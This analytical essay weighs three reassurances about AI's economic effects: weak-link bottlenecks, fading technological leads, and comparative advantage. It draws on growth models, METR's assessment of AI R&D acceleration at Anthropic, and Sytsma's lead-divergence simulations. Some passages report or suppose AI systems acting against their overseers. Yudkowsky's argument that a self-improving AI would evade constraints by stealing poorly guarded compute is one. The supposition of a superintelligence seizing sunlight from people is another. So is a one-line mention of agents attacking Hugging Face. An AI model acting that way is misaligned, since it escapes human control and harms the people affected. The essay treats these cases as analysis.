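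Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of the tasks that now account for a share *s* of gross domestic product (GDP). In their model, GDP would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) to the power σ/(1 − σ). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if the elasticity σ were one half, and by less than 1% at their preferred figure. At that preferred figure, unlimited amounts of all computer work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by a little under a fifth. These estimates hold everything else constant, so they leave out what displaced workers could add by moving into other tasks. They are also sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.75, automating that third of GDP would more than triple output.

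Jones and Tonetti support the model with American data since 1950. They estimate that at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened if businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950. Weak links elsewhere soon limited the gains from better machines for the same tasks, and most growth came from giving machines more tasks. The weakest part of the evidence is the number of tasks automated each year. They got it by asking ChatGPT, and they call it a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster.

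The model also lets automation produce ideas, which lead to more automation. Even so, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, stresses that Charles Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. Byrnes's complaint about economists who don't consider the possibility of very capable AI therefore doesn't apply to Jones. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of why he expects a modest effect. Computers invert matrices (a routine calculation with tables of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

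### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion from the history of technology in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They called AI "normal" because they saw it as similar to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They separated three steps: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Better models speed up the first step, but the last depends on how fast institutions change.

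The main precedent for this argument is the electric motor. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. They took about forty years to learn to give each machine its own motor and reorganize the building and the work to suit. In fields such as medicine and driving, developers also have to learn from real use, where mistakes can kill people, so they need to be cautious even with a more capable model.

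This is a strong argument about how quickly hospitals, schools and banks will change. It applies less to an actor that does not need them. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a new AI system, but the developer can use that system for its own research on the day training ends, and a criminal can use it without waiting for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slow adoption alone to keep people safe. They answer that defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws in software before attackers do. They also oppose keeping advanced AI in a few hands, because that would create single points of failure.

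### The case for explosive growth

People who expect much faster growth often accept that tasks are complements. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reply that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. If AI eventually does every task, the economy grows slowly at first and then extremely fast.

In a simple example with an elasticity of one half, the economy consists of a hundred equal tasks, and AI makes the output of one more task unlimited each year.

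| Tasks automated | Output, compared with the start | Growth from automating one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 2% |
| 90 | 10 | 11% |
| 95 | 20 | 25% |
| 98 | 50 | 100% |

For the first fifty years, growth from automation never exceeds 2% a year. An economist in year fifty could look back at these steady figures and see no sign of an explosion, although the rate of automation never changes. Lucas's warning about past trends applies here even without a strategic actor.

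Growth could stay moderate if the last tasks were far harder to automate than the first. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this possibility but think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because it would require a very large gap between the computing power AI needs to start speeding up growth and the computing power it needs to do every job.

Jones and Tonetti agree that full automation leads to explosive growth, but they doubt that full automation will come soon, or at all. They mention comforting a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building as work that people may do for decades. If 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited output on the other 95% would multiply production by about 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5%.

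Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different expected dates for full automation. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to a talk by Jones, notes that growth in his fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, predicting that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. An economy doubles in just under six years at 13% and in under three at 30%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity can occur despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

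Historical data cannot settle whether bottlenecks will limit how fast AI can grow, because they come from a period when machines could do very little of the thinking. A sudden jump in total output over the next few years still looks unlikely on this evidence, because AI would have to take over physical and personal work as well as computer work.

### Who owns the scarce input

Whether the cap on output is good news for most people depends on what *B* is. If *B* is ordinary human labour, billions of people own it and no one can withhold much of it. The 99% share of income then goes to workers, and employers have to compete for them. This reassuring version of the argument holds as long as people can do something valuable that AI cannot.

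If *B* is chips, electricity or permits, a few owners may receive the 99%. Five hyperscalers already own most of the world's AI compute. A profession could hold a similar position if the law let only its members do the last human step in a process, such as approving a building or a drug. In these cases the bottleneck argument is a fairly good guide to who will gain power.

An owner of all of *B* would have little to gain from a general shortage. If *A* were at 99 and the owner cut the supply of *B* from 1 to 0.5, output would fall by half and so would the owner's income. Cournot's monopolist profits by making less, but this owner already receives nearly everything users can pay. Its power lies in choosing who gets *B*, because a customer it refuses can produce nothing, however much *A* the customer has.

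An actor can also raise the cap. At *A* = 99, one more unit of *A* adds about 0.0002 to output, while one more unit of *B* adds 1.94. An actor with plenty of AI would therefore use it to ease the bottleneck. The actor could design chips that need less memory, look for cheaper ways to train models, or lobby for permits to build power stations.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. The reaction would grow if each neutron led to more than one new neutron on average, and die out if it led to fewer. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Fermi controlled it with rods that absorbed neutrons, and the uranium could not push them back out. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system trying to improve itself would look for ways around whatever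 was holding it back, as economists expect any rational agent to do. It might, for example, steal poorly guarded computing power.

The comparison shows why a bottleneck may fail to constrain such a system, but not how quickly the system could get around it. A memory factory takes years to build even with a perfect design. A physical bottleneck can therefore constrain an actor for several years if the actor has to build more of the scarce input, but for much less time if it can buy the input, steal it or learn to use less.

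### Why harm need not scale with output

Weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even while they delay its benefits. Jones himself makes this point, noting that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to a single link can be very harmful. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the formula, with *A* at 99 and *B* at 1, destroying nine tenths of *A* lowers output by about 8%, while destroying nine tenths of *B* lowers it by 90%. An attacker can cause the larger loss without matching the economy's output, because it only has to reach the scarce part.

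GDP is also a poor measure of what an ability makes possible. The ability to produce unlimited software might raise GDP by only 2%, but it could also let one group break into most of the world's computers. A coup or an engineered disease would not show up as growth. OpenAI's agents did not need a booming economy to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

Other harms depend on how widely people use AI, so slow growth in its use leaves more time to respond to them. Mass unemployment, for example, requires employers in many industries to reorganise their work, and the heat and pollution from data centres rise as more are built.

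### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies are the first place to look for a failing bottleneck, since they can apply each new model to their own work at once. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used the constant-elasticity formula to estimate how much more research this meant. (The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and some colleagues disagree.)

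Code is only one input to research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The result hardly changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. If other work is a tight bottleneck, researchers shift their time towards it, so writing eight times as much code requires a much larger speedup in coding. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to make coding 23 times faster, which would free a great deal of time for other work.

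The figures also rule out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which extra code is useless without an equal increase in other work. If that bottleneck existed, researchers would stop coding once they had enough code, and the amount of code could at most double.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI tends to help most with unimportant code. It could be lower, since AI also writes longer programs for the same purpose and people use it to produce things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Research also needs compute for experiments. On a rough formula that Kwa cites, overall progress is only 1.8 times as fast when researchers are 2.8 times as productive, and it doubles in speed only when they are 3.5 times as productive.

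METR then examined the company from the inside for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the numbers:

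- On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
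- AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress if bottlenecks are strong. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the figure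 may now be around ten. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff produced estimates as high as 12, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR gave them little weight.

If Cotra is right, the bottleneck is severe, because a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled progress, but that is still a doubling. The bottleneck also means that AI researchers, human or artificial, now need compute for experiments most, which favours whoever can supply it.

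*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

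Anthropic's own statements have become firmer. As Cotra explains, its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI research by AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for the sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had gone further about the recent past. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning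 threshold.

### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind came to the opposite conclusion about itself a few weeks earlier. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was taking over some components of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and investment in the organisation.

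However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He said this in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November.

The report and the interview may both be accurate. AI's contribution could have grown in the weeks between them. Or AI could have been helping all along, but only enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, so the index kept rising at its old rate. An interview is also less precise evidence than a safety report, and "a major factor" could describe either a useful tool or a doubling of speed.

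Benchmark scores can also rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method can raise scores for a year or two and then yield no further gains. METR thought causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's gains in late 2025.

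If Anthropic really has doubled its pace while Google DeepMind has not, shortages of chips and skilled people are not slowing every developer equally. Google owns far more compute than Anthropic, so compute ownership alone would not explain the difference.

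## The argument that technological leads fade

If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before and its rivals are not, its lead will grow unless they can learn from it. The usual reassurance is that they can, because engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and rivals study the leader's products and train their own models on its models' answers (distillation). Cheaper versions appear, prices fall, and the lead shrinks. This spread of technology, which economists call diffusion, has eroded most earlier leads.

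There is good evidence that followers have kept up so far, but much less about whether they could keep up with a leader that tried to stop them.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers learned in training so that anyone can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open models by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese developer Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

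For January to May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by four months on average, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. It counted an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference in scores could be due to chance. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

Public tests may understate how far followers lag, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model matched American models about two months old on benchmarks its developer had chosen, but it matched one about eight months old on CAISI's benchmarks, some of them unpublished. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of about six months for a Chinese model released in June.

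Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Britain's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The leading closed developers are also close to one another in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capability index, just below two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI that shared first place.

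Companies that trail the leader also push prices down. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that the low price of an earlier Kimi model raised doubts about how long American companies could charge a premium.

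### What a lag in months leaves out

The gap in ability between leading and trailing AI models can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla estimated that open models reach a given task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, about 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length that the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If faster AI research halved that doubling time and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, closed models could handle tasks three times as long.

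The comparisons also cover only publicly available models, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps its best model for its own research.

Even a short lead may be long enough to do harm. A group with four months' sole use of a powerful hacking model could break into many systems before anyone else had a comparable tool. Diffusion limits how long that group stays ahead, but it also gives the tool to more people. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build software attacks in ten tests, and people who run an open model themselves can remove its safeguards anyway. The argument that leads fade is therefore more reassuring about one actor dominating the rest than about misuse by many.

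### A leader, a follower and four gaps

Whether a lead fades also depends on how the leader uses it. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it reinforces itself. A country or bloc has a decisive economic advantage if the gap widens on its own until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. The term refers to the ability to dominate, whether or not the leader wants to use it.

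The model follows two economies, and assumes that AI can do any work that people do. It tracks the gaps between them in four things:

- technology, meaning how productive AI and other labour are
- deployment, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does
- hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supplies
- capital, meaning other machines and buildings.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

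Income per head depends on technology, deployment and capital. If the technology and deployment gaps add up to 1, the leader is about twice as rich as the follower at first, and 2.7 times as rich once its capital has grown to match. Slow investment can therefore delay an income gap, but it does not close the technology gap.

### How a lead can widen without self-improving AI

Suppose for now that hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over. Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap. They then change each year as follows:

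Change in *x* = λx·*x* + β·*z*

Change in *z* = ρ·*x* + λz·*z*

The four constants are rates per year.

- β is the strength of learning by doing. Companies that run more AI gather experience and data that help them improve it.
- ρ is how strongly better technology leads to wider deployment.
- λx is the rate at which a technology lead grows or shrinks by itself. Copying makes it negative. AI that improves AI could make it positive.
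- λz is the same rate for a deployment lead. Sytsma always assumes it is negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader runs out of new places to use it.

When λx and λz are both negative, each lead would fade if it stood alone. The two together still widen if

βρ > λxλz

Suppose the technology gap is held at 1, ρ is 0.9 and λz is −0.2. Each year the deployment gap gains 0.9 and loses a fifth of its size, so it levels off at 4.5. If β is also 0.9 and λx is −0.2, a deployment gap of that size adds 4.05 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.2.

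These numbers come from a setting that Sytsma calls the development flywheel. The gap widens because 0.9 × 0.9 (0.81) is far more than 0.2 × 0.2 (0.04). In another setting, the scaling wall, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both fading rates are −0.25. Here 0.05 × 0.1 (0.005) is far less than 0.25 × 0.25 (0.0625), so the two sides converge.

The condition does not depend on the size of the lead, so if the loop is strong enough, a small lead grows as surely as a large one, though it takes longer to matter. This result assumes that the constants do not change. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the lead could stop growing at some very large but finite size.

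### When hardware is scarce

Scarce hardware should slow both the leader and the follower, since neither can run AI without chips, even if the follower has copied the technology. But a richer leader can buy more chips. In Sytsma's second route to dominance, income pays for hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and so raises income.

When investment adjusts quickly, the gap widens by this route if

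βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ is how strongly an income lead speeds up the growth of the hardware lead, and λh is the rate at which a hardware lead fades. Three of Sytsma's settings give these results:

| Setting | Hardware plentiful: βρ and λxλz | Hardware scarce: βμ and λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, converges | 0.0005 < 0.06, converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens | 0.01 < 0.015, converges |
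| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.09 > 0.02, widens |

In the stable gap setting, a lead that would widen with plentiful hardware shrinks when hardware is scarce, but about half of it remains after thirty years. In the flywheel setting, the technology gap still grows when hardware is scarce, but more slowly. It would eventually double every four and a half years, compared with about every year when hardware is plentiful.

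In a newsletter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that efficiency gains like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek can close a capability gap without closing the infrastructure gap. Most of the lag figures above measure only capability. A country could be three months behind on test scores and have only a tenth of the leader's chips.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

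Nobody knows the true values of these constants, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results after 20 years:

| Head start and investment | Converging | Widening, but less than a hundredfold income gap | Hundredfold income gap |
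|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

Across all the combinations, about 20–24% of runs converged and 39–62% reached a hundredfold gap. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower for two decades. In the middle group, the leader ended only about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged.

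These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The most important range is the one for λx, from −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of it is positive, and the gap widens in these simulations whenever λx is positive. This choice of range therefore guaranteed that more than 60% of the runs would diverge. Unsurprisingly, then, 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap had self-reinforcing technology.

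The upper limit of 0.50 assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite copying. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1, and only a quarter of the range would be positive.

The runs with a negative λx are a better test of the diffusion argument, because a technology lead does fade by itself in those runs. There should have been about 1,500 of them. More than half converged, and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap, nearly all through the hardware route. Even these results may be too pessimistic, because Sytsma let β and ρ go as high as 1 without historical data to support that range. The product βρ averages 0.25, while λxλz can be at most 0.108.

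Copying may also be faster than the model allows. The model's lower limit for λx comes from studies of how quickly the value of companies' research declines. If a follower only copied and stayed four months behind, its λx would be about −3, ten times that limit. With λz at −0.2, the gap would then widen only if βρ exceeded 0.6, which happens in fewer than one in ten random draws. Real followers do their own research too, so −3 overstates how much they copy, but copying at even a third of that speed would keep many of the gaps from widening.

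But the lag figures do not establish the future sign of λx, because they come mostly from years when AI contributed little to AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this has begun to change.

### What a late response achieves

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it waited to act until the leader was five times as rich. In one policy, full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's chips and supply chains. In the other, ecosystem containment, the follower uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

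| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Denial usually fails against self-reinforcing technology because it leaves the self-reinforcement in place. Medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04, so a leader that starts at 0.30 still has 0.26. Acting earlier helps somewhat, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of these cases when it began early enough.

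Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing may matter more than its strength. The figures for the slower routes fit this conclusion poorly, because tripling the policy's strength raised the success rate from 30% to 93% with no earlier start. But those figures come from only about 80 runs.

A follower with a fifth of the leader's income also probably couldn't cut off the leader's chip supply unless it had a chokepoint of its own, as China has with rare earths. The leader might then retaliate, which the model leaves out.

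### What a leader could change, and how a follower could answer

In the simulations, the leader does not deliberately exclude rivals. Sytsma assumes competitive markets and acknowledges that this leaves out market power, which may prove central to the economics of AI. The leader gets ahead by learning and investing, but its leads fade at fixed rates, which a strategic leader would try to change.

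| Move | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Leader blocks distillation, keeps its staff or hires its rivals' | λx moves towards zero, so the technology lead fades more slowly |
| Leader denies chips to rivals | The hardware gap grows at once, and λh moves towards zero |
| Leader signs exclusive contracts with customers | λz moves towards zero |
| Follower copies faster or recruits the leader's engineers | λx becomes more negative |
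| Follower's allies pool chips and build factories | The hardware gap shrinks, and λh becomes more negative |

When the two sides of the condition are close, a small change can determine whether the lead fades or widens. In the stable gap setting with scarce hardware, λx and λh are both −0.15, μ is 0.05, and the lead fades because 0.01 is less than 0.015. If the leader denies rivals chips and moves λh to −0.10, the 0.015 falls to 0.0075 and the lead starts to widen. Retaining talent could have the same effect. With λh back at −0.15, moving λx to −0.09 would lower the 0.015 to 0.009, which is also below 0.01.

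The follower can respond to the loss of chips by copying twice as fast. λx then goes from −0.15 to −0.30, the second number returns to 0.015, and the lead fades again.

In the scaling wall setting with scarce hardware, by contrast, the leader would have to prevent almost all copying, moving λx from −0.25 to about −0.002. The diffusion argument is therefore robust in this setting, even if the leader knows exactly which rate to change.

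An alliance can also change who is ahead. If two followers each have half as much hardware as the leader, together they can match it, as long as they share models and coordinate what they build. If pooling only narrows the gap, the gain is temporary, because a strong enough feedback loop will widen it again. But if the allies pull ahead in technology and hardware, the same loop starts to widen their lead.

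American policy towards China already tests how far a leader can slow diffusion. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That lag would be longer than most recent estimates but well within the historical range.

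Slowing diffusion also hurts the leader. A company can protect a model from distillation by not selling access to it, but then it earns nothing from customers and learns nothing from their use, which weakens the loop that would widen its lead. This tradeoff protects followers as long as the leader needs customers to pay for its next model, but much less if the leader has enough money to keep its best model private and use it for AI research.

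## The argument that people will still be needed as workers and customers

A company that depends on its workers and customers has a reason to care whether the workers are fed and the customers can pay. A popular reassurance about advanced AI is that this dependence will last, because there will always be some work worth paying people to do and because companies that impoverish the public will have nobody to sell to. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy".

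The claim that people will still be needed as workers usually rests on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo published in 1817. The principle is correct, but it implies less than people often think.

### A machine that is better at both tasks

Suppose that a machine and a woman who rents a small plot of land can each spend the day growing food or mending clothes.

| | Food grown in a day | Garments mended in a day | Food given up per garment |
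|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Woman | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The machine is twenty times better than the woman at growing food and ten times better at mending. But the machine could grow 3 units of food in the time it takes to mend a garment, and the woman could grow only 1.5 in the time she takes. She has a comparative advantage in mending because she gives up less food to do it. If the owner pays her 2 units of food per garment, she earns 4 units a day instead of the 3 she could have grown. The owner pays her those 4 units for mending two garments, and the machine can grow 6 units in the time it would have spent mending them.

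Any price between 1.5 and 3 makes both sides better off than without trade. The theorem guarantees such a price whenever the two sides give up different amounts per garment, however much better the machine is at everything. It takes as given the land, tools and skills that each side has, and assumes that trading costs nothing. The joint gain here is 3 units a day, so the owner would have no reason to hire her if he had to spend more than that on checking her work.

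The theorem does not imply that the wage will be high enough to live on, that she will keep her land, or that a stronger party would rather trade with her than take what she has.

### When the wage does not cover the food

Now suppose that she needs 2 units of food a day to live, and that a new machine can either mend 120 garments a day or, as before, grow 60 units of food. The machine's owner gives up half a unit of food for each garment it mends, so nobody will give her more than 1 unit a day for the two garments she can mend.

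If she still had her plot, she would gain from the new machine. She could grow 3 units of food, eat 2, and trade the third for more mending than she could have done in the time it took to grow it. But her landlord has sold the plot to a company that wants it for machines. Now she can only mend, and the most she can earn is 1 unit. She still has a comparative advantage in mending, because she no longer gives up any food to do it. Earning 1 unit is better than earning none, but it is too little to live on, so she starves.

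If she had owned the plot but had the same skills, the company would have had to buy it from her, and she might have lived well on the money.

A hundred small companies that take prices as given could bid the land away from her just as easily, without anyone planning it. But a strategic employer has an extra reason to buy it. With the older machine, her day's mending saved the owner 6 units, and she would have refused to do it for less than the 3 she could grow. Without the plot, a sole employer could pay her 2, so it would gain a unit a day in lower wages from buying the land, even if it left the field empty. If several employers competed for her, they would bid her wage up towards 6, and losing the plot would matter much less.

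### Sunlight and horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a larger version of this argument in 2024, in reply to people who expect superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that wanted all of the sun's energy would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of it by letting sunlight reach Earth. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and a man with that fortune does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. People could trade for the sunlight only if they offered something that the AI could not get elsewhere with fewer resources, and machines running on that sunlight would probably produce more than people could.

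Yudkowsky argues that Ricardo's arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes both parties go on existing whatever happens. A horse can have a comparative advantage in pulling carts and still earn less than its hay costs. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million around 1912 to about 4.5 million in 1959.

A later analysis reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that the theorem of comparative advantage never applied to horses. The theorem compares trading with being left alone, but horses did not own themselves and could not refuse to work.

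In Ricardo's own example, making one unit each of cloth and wine takes England 220 hours and Portugal 170, or 390 in total. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they need only 360 hours for the same output. Under free trade, both countries get a share of the 30 hours saved. A king of England who had conquered Portugal would give everyone the same jobs, because that is still the most efficient arrangement, but he could keep all 30 hours for himself.

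The sunlight argument depends on an AI that wants as much energy as it can get, does not care about people and is strong enough to take what it wants. Economics cannot settle whether anyone will build one. But Yudkowsky was answering the narrower claim that people would be safe even from such an AI, and his answer is sound.

### What could keep wages up

Those who argue that people will still be needed have better arguments than the theorem alone. The best known is that compute will stay scarce, so its owners will have more valuable uses for it than many of the jobs people do. Econlib, an economics website, compares AI to a master weaver in the 1800s who could wind bobbins faster than any apprentice but left the winding to one because the weaver's time was more valuable at the loom. Similarly, an AI system that reads X-rays better than a radiologist may be needed for other scans and so be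 unavailable to talk with the patient.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what this implies for wages, assuming that AI can do any job with enough compute and that the amount of compute keeps growing. An employer will then pay a worker up to the value of the compute the worker saves. If it would take $30,000 of compute to produce a translator's annual output, the translator can earn up to $30,000, even in a world with far more AI than people.

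In the model, workers' wages never reach zero, and on average they are higher than before AGI. Some work, such as crafts or hospitality, may stay entirely human because the economy can grow without more of it. But AI eventually takes part in all the work that growth depends on, because any of that work done by people alone would hold back the rest of the economy.

Once AI can do everything, the most that workers can receive as a share of national income is

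*H*/(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's compute and *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. If both are 100, workers get at most half. If *Q* grows to 9,900, they get at most 1%, although their wages may not have changed. Employers would hardly notice a strike.

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each job eventually stops falling. Until then, the ceiling on wages can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the translator's $30,000 would become about $2,300 after one year and less than $200 after two.

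Econlib replies that chips are approaching a physical limit, since today's transistors could shrink by a factor of only about 140 before they reached the width of an atom. That limit is weak evidence about wages, because AI can get cheaper without smaller transistors. Econlib itself reports that the cost of running one grade of AI system fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, when transistors hardly shrank. Its other point, that AI will always need land and electricity, is stronger, but people also need land and may have to compete with AI for it.

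The scarcity argument looks fairly good for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, while the world has more than three billion workers. However, the same chips could run billions of copies of efficient open models.

A second defence is that people will still want some work to be done by other people. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one kind of work that could stay scarce is the relational sector, meaning work that customers value because a person does it. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, but the best players still earn a living. Restrepo doubts that this preference applies to all work, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it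 lacked the human touch.

In entertainment, sport and companionship, the preference for human workers seems more durable. It also protects wages better than scarce compute does, because cheaper machines don't threaten jobs that customers won't let a machine do. Pay could even rise with customers' incomes, as musicians' pay did. But this requires customers who have incomes. If a few thousand people own nearly everything, the number of these jobs depends on how much human company and entertainment they want. Similarly, the number of horses in America has partly recovered, to more than six million, mostly because people enjoy riding.

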